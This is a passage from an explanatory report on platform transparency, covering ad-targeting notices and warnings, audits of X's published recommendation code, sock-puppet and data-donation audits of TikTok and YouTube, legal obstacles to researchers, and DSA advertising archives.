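Even an accurate notice protects a user only if she sees it, understands how it applies to her and then resists the message. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) studied the second step in two online experiments with 828 British women aged 18 to 40. Each woman saw ten advertisements for beauty products. Five were designed for extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five for introverts. She judged whether each one was aimed at her own personality. Guessing would be right half of the time.

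In the first experiment, with 284 women, one group spent a few minutes answering eight questions about extraversion and learning how they compared with other people. A control group did the same with questions about their affinity for technology. The first group judged 90% of the advertisements correctly and the control group 64%, a difference of 26 percentage points (95% credible interval 18 to 35).

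The second experiment, with 544 women, tested the parts of this training separately. Women who answered the extraversion questions without receiving a result were right 83% of the time. Those who only read a description of extraversion were right 72% of the time, about the same as women who read about affinity for technology (70%). So reading a description of the targeted trait did not help on its own, apparently because the women also had to consider how extraverted they were themselves. An Article 27 statement is also a general description, and readers don't have to assess their own traits to read it.

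The training would be harder to use outside the laboratory. The women knew they were looking for targeted advertisements, and only one trait mattered. If Meta's software picks an audience by predicting who will click, people may have no named trait to reflect on. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also measured only whether the women recognised targeted advertisements, not whether recognising them made them less persuasive.

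#### A warning at the moment of exposure

Fabbri proposes moving explanations out of the terms of service and into the feed, possibly as pop-ups. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested a pop-up that covered the advertisement until the participant closed it. In the final version, participants read that the advertisement seemed to be written in a style tailored to appeal to them, probably because of psychological microtargeting.

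The researchers chose people who scored high or low on the personality trait of openness to experience and showed each of them 15 real political advertisements from Facebook. Ten matched the person's level of openness, and five of those ten came with the warning. Participants rated each advertisement's persuasiveness on a five-point scale. The researchers ran the experiment three times, with 666, 432 and 669 people.

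Without a warning, the matching advertisements scored 0.22, 0.15 and 0.17 points higher than the others in the three experiments. The warning reduced their scores by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points, and only the last reduction was distinguishable from zero, narrowly (p = 0.046). On a simple average, the warning removed a little under a quarter of the advantage from targeting.

Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no meaningful effect, which is somewhat stronger than their results support. They counted any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible. The whole advantage of targeting was only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a warning could have removed more than half of it and its effect would still have counted as negligible. The results are good evidence that a warning leaves most of the advantage in place, but weaker evidence that it does nothing.

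Some participants may have taken the warning as a sign that the advertisement suited them, much as people can mistake a declared default for advice. They also had little cause for resentment, since they knew their personality scores came from surveys they had filled in themselves. People may react differently to a less welcome disclosure. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite Kim, Barasz and John (2019), who found that advertisements became less effective when people learned that the targeting relied on information from outside the platform or on traits inferred without their input. If so, advertisers and platforms have the least reason to write the notices that are most likely to change behaviour.

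### The case for notices that most users ignore

Defenders of notices reply that most users don't need to read them, because a single careful reader, such as a journalist or regulator, can start an investigation that changes the system for everyone. Carrella and colleagues likewise suggest that warnings which fail to protect individuals might still raise awareness of targeting and so lead to regulation.

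There is some evidence that explanations help outsiders scrutinise platforms. TikTok's explanations gave specific reasons, and without these Mousavi and colleagues could not have shown that the explanations were false. Andreou and colleagues collected the explanations for 26,173 Facebook advertisements from ordinary people's browsers, and so learned things about targeting that Facebook had not offered to researchers. Article 27 also gives complainants a legal basis. The Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom relied on it, among other articles, when it sued Meta over how hard it was for users to find a feed that did not use profiling and to keep it on.

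If investigators are the main readers of an ad explanation, accuracy and completeness matter more than brevity. Andreou and colleagues note that a regulator checking for discrimination might need every attribute an advertiser used, though the full list could overwhelm a curious user. Facebook's old practice of showing one common attribute was particularly bad for investigators. An advertiser who wanted to hide a sensitive behavioural attribute could add "all mobile devices", which applied to two billion people, and the explanation would probably mention only that.

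A platform could serve both kinds of reader by linking a short notice to a full record of the targeting. Of the 67 advertising notices that Guo and Wei found, 17 linked to a history, log or archive, and none included instructions for contesting the decision to show the user the advertisement.

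## What published source code reveals

Source code gives investigators far more detail than a notice to users, because it contains the instructions that select and order posts. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code. When X first did so in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

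In November 2026 Bekavac and Mayer published an audit of how much an outsider can learn from X's code. Such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, of which only one, an audit of news apps, had inspected source code directly.

### The releases from 2023 to 2026

Twitter's 2023 release fell well short of Musk's promise. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that the release included the ranking code, but that key settings, the list of inputs and the trained model's internal numbers were missing or reduced to placeholders. In *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’*, Robison (2023) reported critics' complaint that nobody could understand the code without the missing data.

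The ranking weights came from an explanatory file in a companion code repository, and accounts of them still differ. The NYU center and Engadget both say a reply counts as much as 27 reposts, which would equal 54 likes, while Bekavac and Mayer say it counts as much as 27 likes. Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that Twitter changed the file soon after the release. That change may explain the difference.

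Musk also said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. Over the next two and a half years, X made two substantive updates to the public code, in July 2023 and September 2025. Social Media Today wrongly reported that X never updated it. The 2025 update added about 65,000 lines and brought Grok, the large language model from Musk's company xAI, into the code that labels, filters and ranks posts. Bekavac and Mayer audited this version.

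In January 2026 X separately published the code for a rewritten system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes Musk's promise to repeat the release every four weeks. This time X withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons" and left out the trained model and the training data. xAI's *x-algorithm* lists the additions made in May, which were a small trained model and code for classifying posts and placing advertisements. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk pledged in July to publish X's entire code after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that the live system matched it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, pointed out that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

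The much fuller release of 13 August 2026 included the ranking weights in use, the rules for limiting a post's visibility and the code for training the ranking model. PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat* cites a TechCrunch estimate that the public code had grown ten to fifteen times larger. X has continued to update the code. A release in early December changed 211 files, by Mick's count.

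### Tracing a recommendation backwards

The version that Bekavac and Mayer audited has about 615,000 lines of code, spread over dozens of services. Reading it from beginning to end would take too long, and would still miss any settings that X keeps elsewhere. They started instead from the feed a user sees and worked backwards:

1. They listed the components that X described as live or recently changed. They used X's help pages and posts only for this purpose, and relied on the code itself for every finding.
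2. They opened the code that assembles the finished timeline and followed its connections to each component on the list.
3. They set aside any code that nothing in the running feed calls.
4. They traced each piece of information a component uses to its origin, until they either found the origin in the release or ran out of code to follow.
5. They graded each component, and recorded a "dead-end" wherever running code depends on something X did not publish.

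The grades describe how much an outsider can check:

- **Fully inspectable:** the release contains both the logic and the values it uses. Anyone can recalculate the formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance.
- **Parameter-dependent:** the logic is visible, but X can set the values elsewhere. The reduction for posts by strangers, for example, has a default value that X may override.
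- **Interface only:** the code requests a result from an outside service or a private model, so a reader can see what comes back but not how the service produced it. Grok's labels arrive in this way.
- **Opaque:** the code contains little more than a name. X keeps a list of "evergreen" posts that get extra chances to appear, but the release does not explain how a post gets onto the list.

#### One reply on its way to a feed

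Bekavac and Mayer show how the grades work by tracing how X's software determines whether to show a reply from a user with a paid blue checkmark to somebody who does not follow that user.

The software first finds the reply in one of about 35 sources of posts by strangers. An auditor can see that these sources exist but not which ones X has switched on, and several of them search indexes outside the release. Filters then check that the reply is less than 48 hours old, is not a duplicate and is new to this viewer, and an auditor can inspect these rules in full.

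Next, outside services supply the software with the author's checkmark status, a score for how closely the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. They also supply the predictions of the ranking model, Navi, which estimates the probabilities of 15 reactions. The code combines these probabilities into a total, using weights that X sets elsewhere. By default, it multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves the reply with 56.25% of its score.

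Four more filters can now remove the reply if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. An auditor can read the rule that removes spam but can't see why Grok labelled something as spam. If the reply isn't removed, the software places it among about twenty other elements, such as advertisements and suggested accounts, whose positions are written into the code. One of these elements, a row of videos, depends on a product that is missing from the release.

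An auditor can therefore confirm that a three-day-old reply would not get through, but cannot work out whether a fresh one would.

### Where the trail ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends in all. Most of them concern the questions below.

| Question an auditor cannot answer | What the release contains | What X would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Which reactions does the feed reward? | 30 ranking weights, each with a default of zero | The values in use |
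| How much does a paid checkmark help? | Code that passes checkmark status to the ranking model | The model, or its scores for pairs of posts that differ only in the checkmark |
| What makes Grok call a post spam or low quality, and how often is it wrong? | Names of labels, and filters that act on them | Grok's prompts, definitions of the labels and error rates for each one |
| How does X choose evergreen posts? | Extra search routes for them, switched off by default | The selection criteria and a sample of the chosen posts |
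| Which components are running? | Switches for Grok's labels, a second ranking model and other features | The current position of each switch |

The zeros in the first row are placeholders, which X's servers replace with real values when the system runs. If X ran the code with the defaults, every post would score zero, including the election post and the garden photograph from the earlier example. The release also gives a permitted range for each weight. For 22 of the 30 weights, that range is −10,000 to 10,000, so the code does not show whether X rewards or penalises those reactions.

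The effect of paid checkmarks was easier to investigate in 2023, when the code multiplied the scores of authors who had one by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 feed no longer does this, but its ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status and may have learned to favour authors with a checkmark, mark them down or ignore it.

Grok can also label a post as politically left, right or neutral. A comment in the code describes the label as a statistic that doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the code can record how many posts of each kind it served to an identified viewer, though this is off by default. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether X had turned it on or what other systems might do with the records. They note that inferring the politics of identifiable authors comes close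 to processing data that EU privacy law specially protects.

#### Code that no longer runs

The release also contains old code that could mislead an auditor. When X rebuilt the feed in 2025, it left in parts of three 2023 versions. This old code refers to 36 settings that appear nowhere else in the release, so the settings look like further secrets. X had published all 36 in July 2023, and the published 2025 feed never calls the code that needs them. Some of the settings are for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, so an auditor who skipped the third step might have wrongly announced that X was hiding a rule against its competitors.

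Bekavac and Mayer ask X to mark which code is live and to publish new versions when it changes the live system. Dated versions would let an auditor connect a change in what users see with a change in the code.

American and European law both protect platforms, within limits, from liability for what their users post. Bekavac and Mayer argue that this protection does not cover a platform's own design decisions, such as a boost for paying accounts, so published code could provide evidence in court about who caused a harm. This is unsettled in the United States, where the Supreme Court declined in 2023 to decide whether the protection extends to algorithmic recommendations.

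### What the later releases filled in

Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the rewritten system, so some of their findings describe gaps that X has since closed. Readers of the August 2026 code can see which reactions X rewards. Antipov points out that copying a post's link has 40 times the weight of a like. The code also has a mechanism that lifts some posts by accounts with few followers to around fifteenth place in a feed. It lists dozens of conditions under which X limits a post's reach, including an emergency label that keeps a post out of the home feed.

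In August, X also began testing a tool that lets users download a summary of the labels on their own accounts and posts. The test covers a random group of accounts at least a year old. X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, suggested giving this data and the source code to a chatbot, which could explain why a post had done badly. This is better than publishing code alone, since the rules for limiting posts are of little use to an author who does not know which labels X has applied.

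*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists other gaps, including the trained ranking model, Grok's prompts and the advertising auction. It adds that X replaced several of its cut-offs for severe content with the dummy value 9.99. An anonymous guide is weak evidence, but Mick found a similar gap in the December release, which lacked the final switch for a new penalty.

Publishing more code would not settle whether X actually runs what it publishes, because someone with access to X's servers would have to compare the published code with the code running there. Musk offered this check in July.

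### The case for trade secrecy

Companies that refuse to publish ranking code usually cite trade secrecy. A company may spend years testing small changes on millions of users to find good weights. If it had to publish them, a rival could copy the result without paying for the tests, and every company would have less reason to improve its feed. Robison says many internet companies guard their algorithms like state secrets.

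X's behaviour weakens this argument as it applies to ranking weights. Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub* that X released its code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse it, even commercially. The weights are also tuned to X's models and users, so they would probably be of little use to a rival that has neither. The trained model is a more valuable secret, and X has not released the full version. X's decision to publish also does not prove that publication would be harmless for a company whose main advantage is its ranking.

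But a company can keep a secret from its rivals and still show it to a regulator. The DSA's provision for vetted researchers, for example, formally controls who sees the data. It does not mention source code, although Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that excludes code. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to restrict access to the code, but not to deny it to all outsiders.

Confidential inspection requires the public to trust a small number of inspectors who cannot publish everything they find. Its advantage over voluntary publication is that an inspector who saw the missing material could judge whether X had a good reason for each omission, which outsiders cannot do.

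### The risk of gaming

X cited security when it withheld the weights in January 2026. A ranking system treats reactions as signs that people find a post worthwhile. Authors who know which reactions count most can write posts that provoke them, even if nobody finds the posts worthwhile. Publishing detailed spam rules is riskier still, because a spammer who knows the exact cut-off can stay just below it.

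People do try to use published code to get their posts ranked higher. After X's January release, one thread of advice on how to do this drew more than 350,000 views. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) advised companies to have their employees react to an announcement within its first ten minutes. In August, Houghton's *X Opens Algorithm* (2026) gave musicians similar advice about videos, replies and links.

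Yet the January advice appeared while the weights were secret. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that whoever wrote it could not possibly have drawn such conclusions from what X had released. People evidently still try to game a feed when its weights are secret, but they have to guess, which favours large marketing firms that can afford to run their own tests. Narayanan also raised the risk of gaming in 2023 but did not think it was a good argument against transparency.

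Knowing a weight may also be less useful than it seems. Antipov explains that organised mass complaints are unlikely to bury a post, because a complaint mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person complaining. A complaint also counts only if that person came across the post in the home feed, so complaints from people who followed a link in a group chat should have little effect.

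The argument that publishing code helps people game the system is strongest for spam cut-offs and weakest for ranking weights. Weights show what a company has decided to reward, and the public has an obvious interest in that decision, while exact spam cut-offs are useful mainly to spammers. If *What's missing* is accurate, X made roughly this distinction in August, when it published the weights and blanked out some cut-offs. Regulators and researchers could still inspect those cut-offs in confidence.

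### Language models inside the ranking

X's latest measure against gaming shows why published code is becoming less informative. According to Mick, X added labels in November 2026 for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and Grok decides which posts get them. X says predicted replies no longer count towards a post's ranking if it has the label for replies.

In the earlier example, where a reply was worth 27 likes, the election post scored 0.37 and the garden photograph 0.254. If Grok decides that the election post is fishing for replies, its score drops to 0.10 and the photograph goes on top. A reader who knew every weight and every prediction would still get the order wrong without knowing Grok's opinion of the post. (The switch that Mick could not find controls this penalty, so it may not be active yet.)

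Older systems were easier to examine. Twitter's 2023 code included a program for detecting abuse, and it showed the program's design and eight categories but not its training data. A researcher with access to the full program could have studied where it drew the line between abusive and acceptable posts. In the 2025 code, the corresponding judgements are labels such as "slop" and "low quality", and the standards for them exist only in Grok and its prompts.

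A label's name does not reliably show what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Meta, whose AI agent Muse receives the explanation "safety blocklist" when it cannot open certain websites. The list includes the sites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

Publishing Grok's prompts and internal numbers would help auditors, but it would not let them reproduce X's decisions. A language model can label the same post differently each time it runs. X's software runs the model once on a post and stores the label, so an auditor who runs it again may get a label that X never used. Auditors therefore need the stored labels as well as the prompts.

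The ranking model raises a similar problem. The important change is that X has removed most of the hand-written rules, which were the part outsiders could read. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that X used to rank posts by real numbers of likes and shares and now ranks them by predicted ones, but the 2023 formula also used predictions. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier versions openly revealed a preference for Musk's posts. If the new model learned such a preference from users' behaviour, the code would not show it. Thickstun says that even the engineers who work on these systems are losing sight of how the systems reach decisions.

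Other platforms are moving in the same direction. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has told investors that the company is merging language models with the systems that recommend posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. To find out what such a system favours, auditors have to give it posts and users and observe what it selects.

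## Testing systems from outside and archiving advertisements

A black-box test examines a system without access to its code. Bekavac and Mayer point out that such tests can show how a system behaves, but not why. The evidence comes mainly from scraping, automated accounts, donated data and browser extensions.

### Ways to collect the evidence

Scraping means copying pages or posts in bulk with software. A researcher supplies search terms or a list of accounts, and the program saves the posts it finds, along with their dates and like counts. Scraping works well for studying what a platform carries, such as how many videos promote a certain slimming drug. It reveals little about how the platform ranks posts, because the program usually collects public pages and not the feed the platform would arrange for a particular person. Scrapers also stop working when a platform blocks them or changes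 the layout of its pages.

Researchers can test a platform's recommendations with automated accounts, which they call sock puppets. A program signs in as an invented user, watches or likes videos according to a script, and records what the platform recommends. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) ran such accounts on YouTube from computers in Kyrgyzstan and saved the recommendations from the homepage, search results, sidebar and autoplay. Because researchers control everything an account does, they can trace differences between feeds to differences in behaviour. But the invented users are crude, since most have a single interest and a short history. Platforms also try to ban them.

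EU privacy law lets people request a copy of their records from a platform, which they can then donate to researchers. These records show what real users watched over months of ordinary use. But researchers don't control what donors do, so it is hard to separate the influence of the donors' tastes from that of the platform's recommendations. A YouTube viewing history also leaves out every recommendation the user ignored.

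Volunteers can also install a browser extension, a small program that copies what appears on their screens, as in the 2018 study of Facebook's ad explanations. Researchers can also use an extension to reorder a feed and test a different ranking. Extensions generally miss what people see in phone apps, and the people who install them may not be typical users. Heavy viewers of extreme material, for example, are rare and unlikely to volunteer.

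### A test with paired accounts

Suppose researchers want to know whether watching diet videos to the end makes TikTok recommend more of them. They create two accounts with the same age, sex and location and start them at the same moment. Both scroll through 250 videos and skip each one after three seconds, except that one account watches every diet video to the end. The researchers then count the diet videos among the next 250 recommendations. They do this five times, with new accounts each time, and get these (invented) results:

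| Pair | Diet videos, account that skips everything | Diet videos, account that finishes them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

On average, the accounts that finished diet videos got 4.6 more of them. Someone who had run only the second pair would have reported the opposite. Even five pairs are too few, because the 95% confidence interval, −1.5 to 10.7, includes zero. If 20 pairs gave the same average and spread, the interval would be 2.3 to 6.9, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

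Real feeds vary at least as much as these. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two accounts that behaved identically and found that the hashtags on the videos in their feeds overlapped by only 10% on average.

Researchers have found ways to make comparisons between test accounts more reliable. Kaplan and colleagues tested TikTok's feed controls on accounts cloned from a single initial run, so that the copies shared the same history. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts trained to appear left-leaning or right-leaning, and checked that TikTok's personalization reflected the difference. The researchers identified the recommended videos from the data TikTok's servers sent back and closed the session before any video played, because watching one might have changed the account's profile.

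### Separating YouTube's influence from the viewer's

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to compare what an account watches when it follows YouTube's recommendations with what a real person with the same history chooses to watch. If the account ends up watching far-right videos, that alone doesn't show that the recommendations are the cause, because the person might have chosen even more of those videos unprompted.

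Researchers studying YouTube's recommendations started with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022, and selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 32 were almost entirely centrist and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right material. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the 60 videos the real person had watched next. Of the other three, one took the top video in the sidebar each time, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage. With repeats, this came to 1,304 runs.

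The researchers scored each channel from left (negative) to right (positive), with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08. They then calculated

preference = score of what the person watched − score of what the rule-following account watched

If a person's videos average 0.15 and the account's average 0.06, the difference of 0.09 counts as the person's own preference. A negative difference for a right-wing viewer would mean the recommendations were further right than the viewer's choices.

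For centrist histories the difference was small. For far-right histories, the accounts that followed recommendations drifted towards the centre, and they drifted further when the history contained more far-right videos. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 increased the difference by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 more increased it by half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. An extra experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

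Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how fast YouTube responds when someone's viewing changes. Accounts with a far-right history switched to a centrist person's videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

The researchers conclude that popular claims about manipulation by algorithms are overstated. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube pulls passive viewers to the far right, at least since it changed its algorithm in 2019. They are weaker evidence about viewers who choose among the recommendations. The people in the panel were using YouTube with its recommender running, so the formula counts any influence it had already had on them as preference. None of the three rules imitates a viewer who always picks the most extreme of 30 suggestions, even though the recommender supplies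 those suggestions. The panel also covered only desktop computers, and the accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

### Political videos on TikTok

TikTok's users choose less of what they see, because the "For You" feed plays videos without waiting for them to pick one. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested that feed over 27 weeks of the presidential campaign. Each week they set up 21 new accounts on separate phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, matched by followers and likes. For the next six days they watched whatever TikTok recommended. The team reports in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* that only 323 of 567 runs were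 usable. Runs failed when phones lost their connection or TikTok flagged an account as a bot.

The usable runs produced about 284,000 recommendations. Roughly a quarter had an English transcript, and the political stance of each was classified by a vote among three language models. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material favouring the other side, and most of that consisted of attacks. They saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos at a rate of 5.8%.

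Popularity does not seem to explain the imbalance. The researchers built 48 models of a feed driven only by visible measures such as likes, comments and follower counts, and the real skew was substantially larger than the models predicted. But TikTok also has measures that outsiders cannot see. In addition, 8 of the 12 Democratic training channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators, and TikTok may have responded to that difference rather than to party. The experiment therefore shows a skew in what these accounts saw, but not whether TikTok's design, the supply of videos or the choice of channels caused it.

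*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) provides some similar evidence from X. Researchers ran 120 automated accounts during the same election and found that right-leaning accounts benefited most from exposure outside users' own networks.

### How long a result lasts

In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues set out to repeat earlier tests of TikTok, the oldest more than three years old. The work took about nine person-months. Part of the original code was missing, TikTok had changed its pages, and about one item in four was now an advertisement. TikTok banned five of their accounts during the tests and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers gave up testing there.

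Earlier researchers had found that following a creator had the strongest effect on TikTok's recommendations. Mosnar and colleagues found that viewing time now mattered most, though they based this on differences of only one or two percentage points in how similar the feeds were. When they requested their accounts' records from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts used only through the website. Researchers who find that likes barely matter may therefore have been testing likes that TikTok never counted.

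The choice of measure can also change how much a user's location appears to matter. When Mosnar and colleagues calculated the share of hashtags that videos had in common, accounts in different countries mostly had about a tenth of the overlap that American accounts had with one another. When they instead counted any two videos with a matching hashtag as similar, similarity was about 65% between accounts in different countries and 80% to 90% between American accounts.

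### From exposure to behaviour

Tests with automated accounts measure only what a platform shows, because the accounts have no opinions to change and no money to spend. Ibrahim and colleagues say that they did not measure attitudes or behaviour. They also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report that their feeds had moved towards their own party. This suggests that users notice the skew, but not that it persuades them. The sample was not representative.

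This limitation is serious for studying manipulation. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, point out that recommender systems influence the same behaviour they learn from. An automated account breaks this loop because its script never changes. It treats the hundredth diet video like the first, whereas a teenager might by then have started dieting or become bored. Some researchers now use AI agents as simulated users, as in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). These agents can react in more varied ways, but a change of mind in a simulated user is poor evidence that real people would respond the same way.

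To learn whether a ranking changes people, researchers need to randomly assign real people to different rankings and compare the groups afterwards. The experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X did this, so it could detect a shift in political opinions. Knott and colleagues concluded that the best methods are the ones companies already use internally, and proposed that companies apply them to questions of public interest.

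### Bans and legal threats

Researchers at New York University ran Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to share the advertisements they saw on Facebook. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Clark (2021) gave the company's side in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. Facebook objected that the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames, profile links and data about people who had not installed it. The company had warned the researchers before they launched the extension in 2020, and had offered them its own data on the targeting of election advertisements, which they declined.

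Clark also linked the ban to a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Within days, a senior official there told Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and noted that Facebook had already corrected its claim (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*).

Facebook had a fair point about people who never agreed to take part. But its own data could not replace the extension, because researchers could not use data selected by Facebook to find out what it had omitted. Common Dreams (2021) reported that the ban also cut off the researchers' access to Facebook's public advertising archive. Stray and colleagues describe how a platform can shut down outsiders' tools and then dismiss their findings because the data are incomplete.

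Legal uncertainty can discourage research even when nobody sues. In the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *Platforms vs. PhDs*, institute director Rebekah Tromble supports legal protection for researchers who scrape responsibly but says her institute cannot fund tools that depend on scraping.

American researchers used to worry most about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, and a year later the Department of Justice announced a policy of not charging good-faith security research under it. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) argue that researchers have overlooked anti-fraud laws. An automated account typically has a false name, birth date and location, and the federal wire fraud law covers deception by electronic means. Some earlier writers thought researchers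 were safe because they do not intend to profit from deception. Xiao and colleagues think the question is more difficult, and warn that governments may have a motive to prosecute people who study political disinformation.

EU law may be more permissive. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) argue in *The DSA's Blind Spot* that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits researchers to break a platform's terms of service when they study systemic risks. This is a generous reading, since the provision concerns access to publicly available data and does not mention invented users.

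### Public archives of advertisements

An advertising archive lets people look up advertisements they were never shown. Article 39 of the DSA requires very large platforms to keep one that anybody can search. Each entry must include the advertisement, the person or company behind it, who paid, when it ran, the main criteria used to target or exclude groups of people, and how many people it reached. The platform must keep the entry available until a year after the advertisement last ran, and make reasonable efforts to ensure the information is accurate and complete. The European Commission has found X's archive in breach of these rules.

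A complete archive entry can still omit the most important fact about how an advertisement was delivered. In the earlier betting example, the entry could accurately list the criteria as all adults in a city without mentioning that the platform's predictions had narrowed the audience.

Archives also use the DSA's definition of an advertisement, which covers only messages that a platform is paid to promote. If a cosmetics brand pays an influencer to praise a cream, TikTok receives nothing, so the video is not an advertisement under this definition. TikTok's archive has a section for such videos, but it includes only those that their creators have labelled as commercial.

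Solarova and colleagues collected evidence on how much this leaves out. In December 2025 they ran three pairs of automated accounts in Germany for an hour a day over ten days. In each pair, one account posed as a 16- or 17-year-old and the other as a 20- or 21-year-old, and both had the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). An AI model examined images from 7,095 videos and found advertising, broadly defined, in 1,346 of them. In a sample checked by hand, it identified the type of advertising correctly about nine times out of ten.

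TikTok showed the minors few paid advertisements. The adult interested in fitness received 301 and the minor none. But the model found 237 promotions by creators and brands in the minors' feeds, and only 14 of these were labelled. If the model was right, the other 223, or 94%, would be missing from TikTok's archive.

The researchers also found that about 92% of these promotions matched the minor's interest, and describe this as profiling that the DSA fails to prohibit. The match is to be expected, because the accounts had liked and saved videos on that subject and TikTok showed them more, both promotional and non-promotional. It does not show that any brand chose to target minors. The researchers used only one account for each combination of age and interest, so they could not measure how much feeds vary between identical accounts. This limitation matters less for their finding on labels,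 because a few unusual feeds are unlikely to explain a gap between 14 and 223.

Researchers would need a different test to find out whether an archive omits advertisements that the platform *was* paid to show. They would have to collect advertisements from users' screens and look up each one in the archive, which an extension like NYU's makes possible.

### Political advertisements in the EU

Stricter EU rules for political advertisements took effect on 10 October 2025. The new regulation requires platforms to disclose the sponsor, the spending and the targeting criteria, according to PPC Land's *Google adds political ads to Transparency Center*. It also restricts the use of personal data to target political messages. Sifaoui (2025), in *Political Advertising After the TTPA*, presents the regulation as a response to years of failed voluntary measures by platforms. It also provides for a central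 EU archive, where every online political advertisement must remain for seven years after it last ran, compared with one year under the DSA.

The two largest sellers of online advertising stopped selling political advertisements in the EU before the rules applied. Google announced its decision in November 2024. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would also stop, and it included advertisements on social issues, as PPC Land's *Extensive regulation kills digital political advertising in EU* (2025) reported. Google blamed "significant new operational challenges and legal uncertainties" in a statement reproduced in Cnam's *Présentation de l'équipe sur les publicités politiques en ligne* (2025).

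Google's withdrawal also affected the record of past campaigns. In late September 2025 the Irish newsletter writer Liz Carolan noticed that Google's archive no longer displayed political advertisements from any EU country. 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries* described the data as inaccessible. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025), however, says that the separate report on EU political advertisements would end, but that election advertisements already in it would stay in the general archive, subject to Google's retention policies. Both accounts could be true if the advertisements are still there but users can no longer filter for political ones. Researchers would then have to know which advertisers to look for, and could still lose access to older advertisements when the retention period ends.

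The withdrawals reduce paid political targeting on these platforms, so they should also reduce manipulation through it. They do not stop parties from posting videos or paying influencers, and unlabelled promotions do not appear in the archives. Google also relies on advertisers to declare whether they intend to run political advertisements. An advertiser that wrongly answers no may get its message through as an ordinary advertisement, and nobody searching for political advertisements would find it.

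The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc expected the central EU archive to open in April 2026 at the earliest, at least six months after Meta's exit. Until then, the public record would depend on reports by the political advertisers themselves. An initial analysis of such reports from the 2025 Dutch election, published by AlgoSoc, found "concerning patterns".

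## Researchers' access to platforms' internal data

Outside tests and advertising archives show what a platform put on people's screens. To find out whether a change in ranking affected what people did, researchers usually need records that only the company holds.

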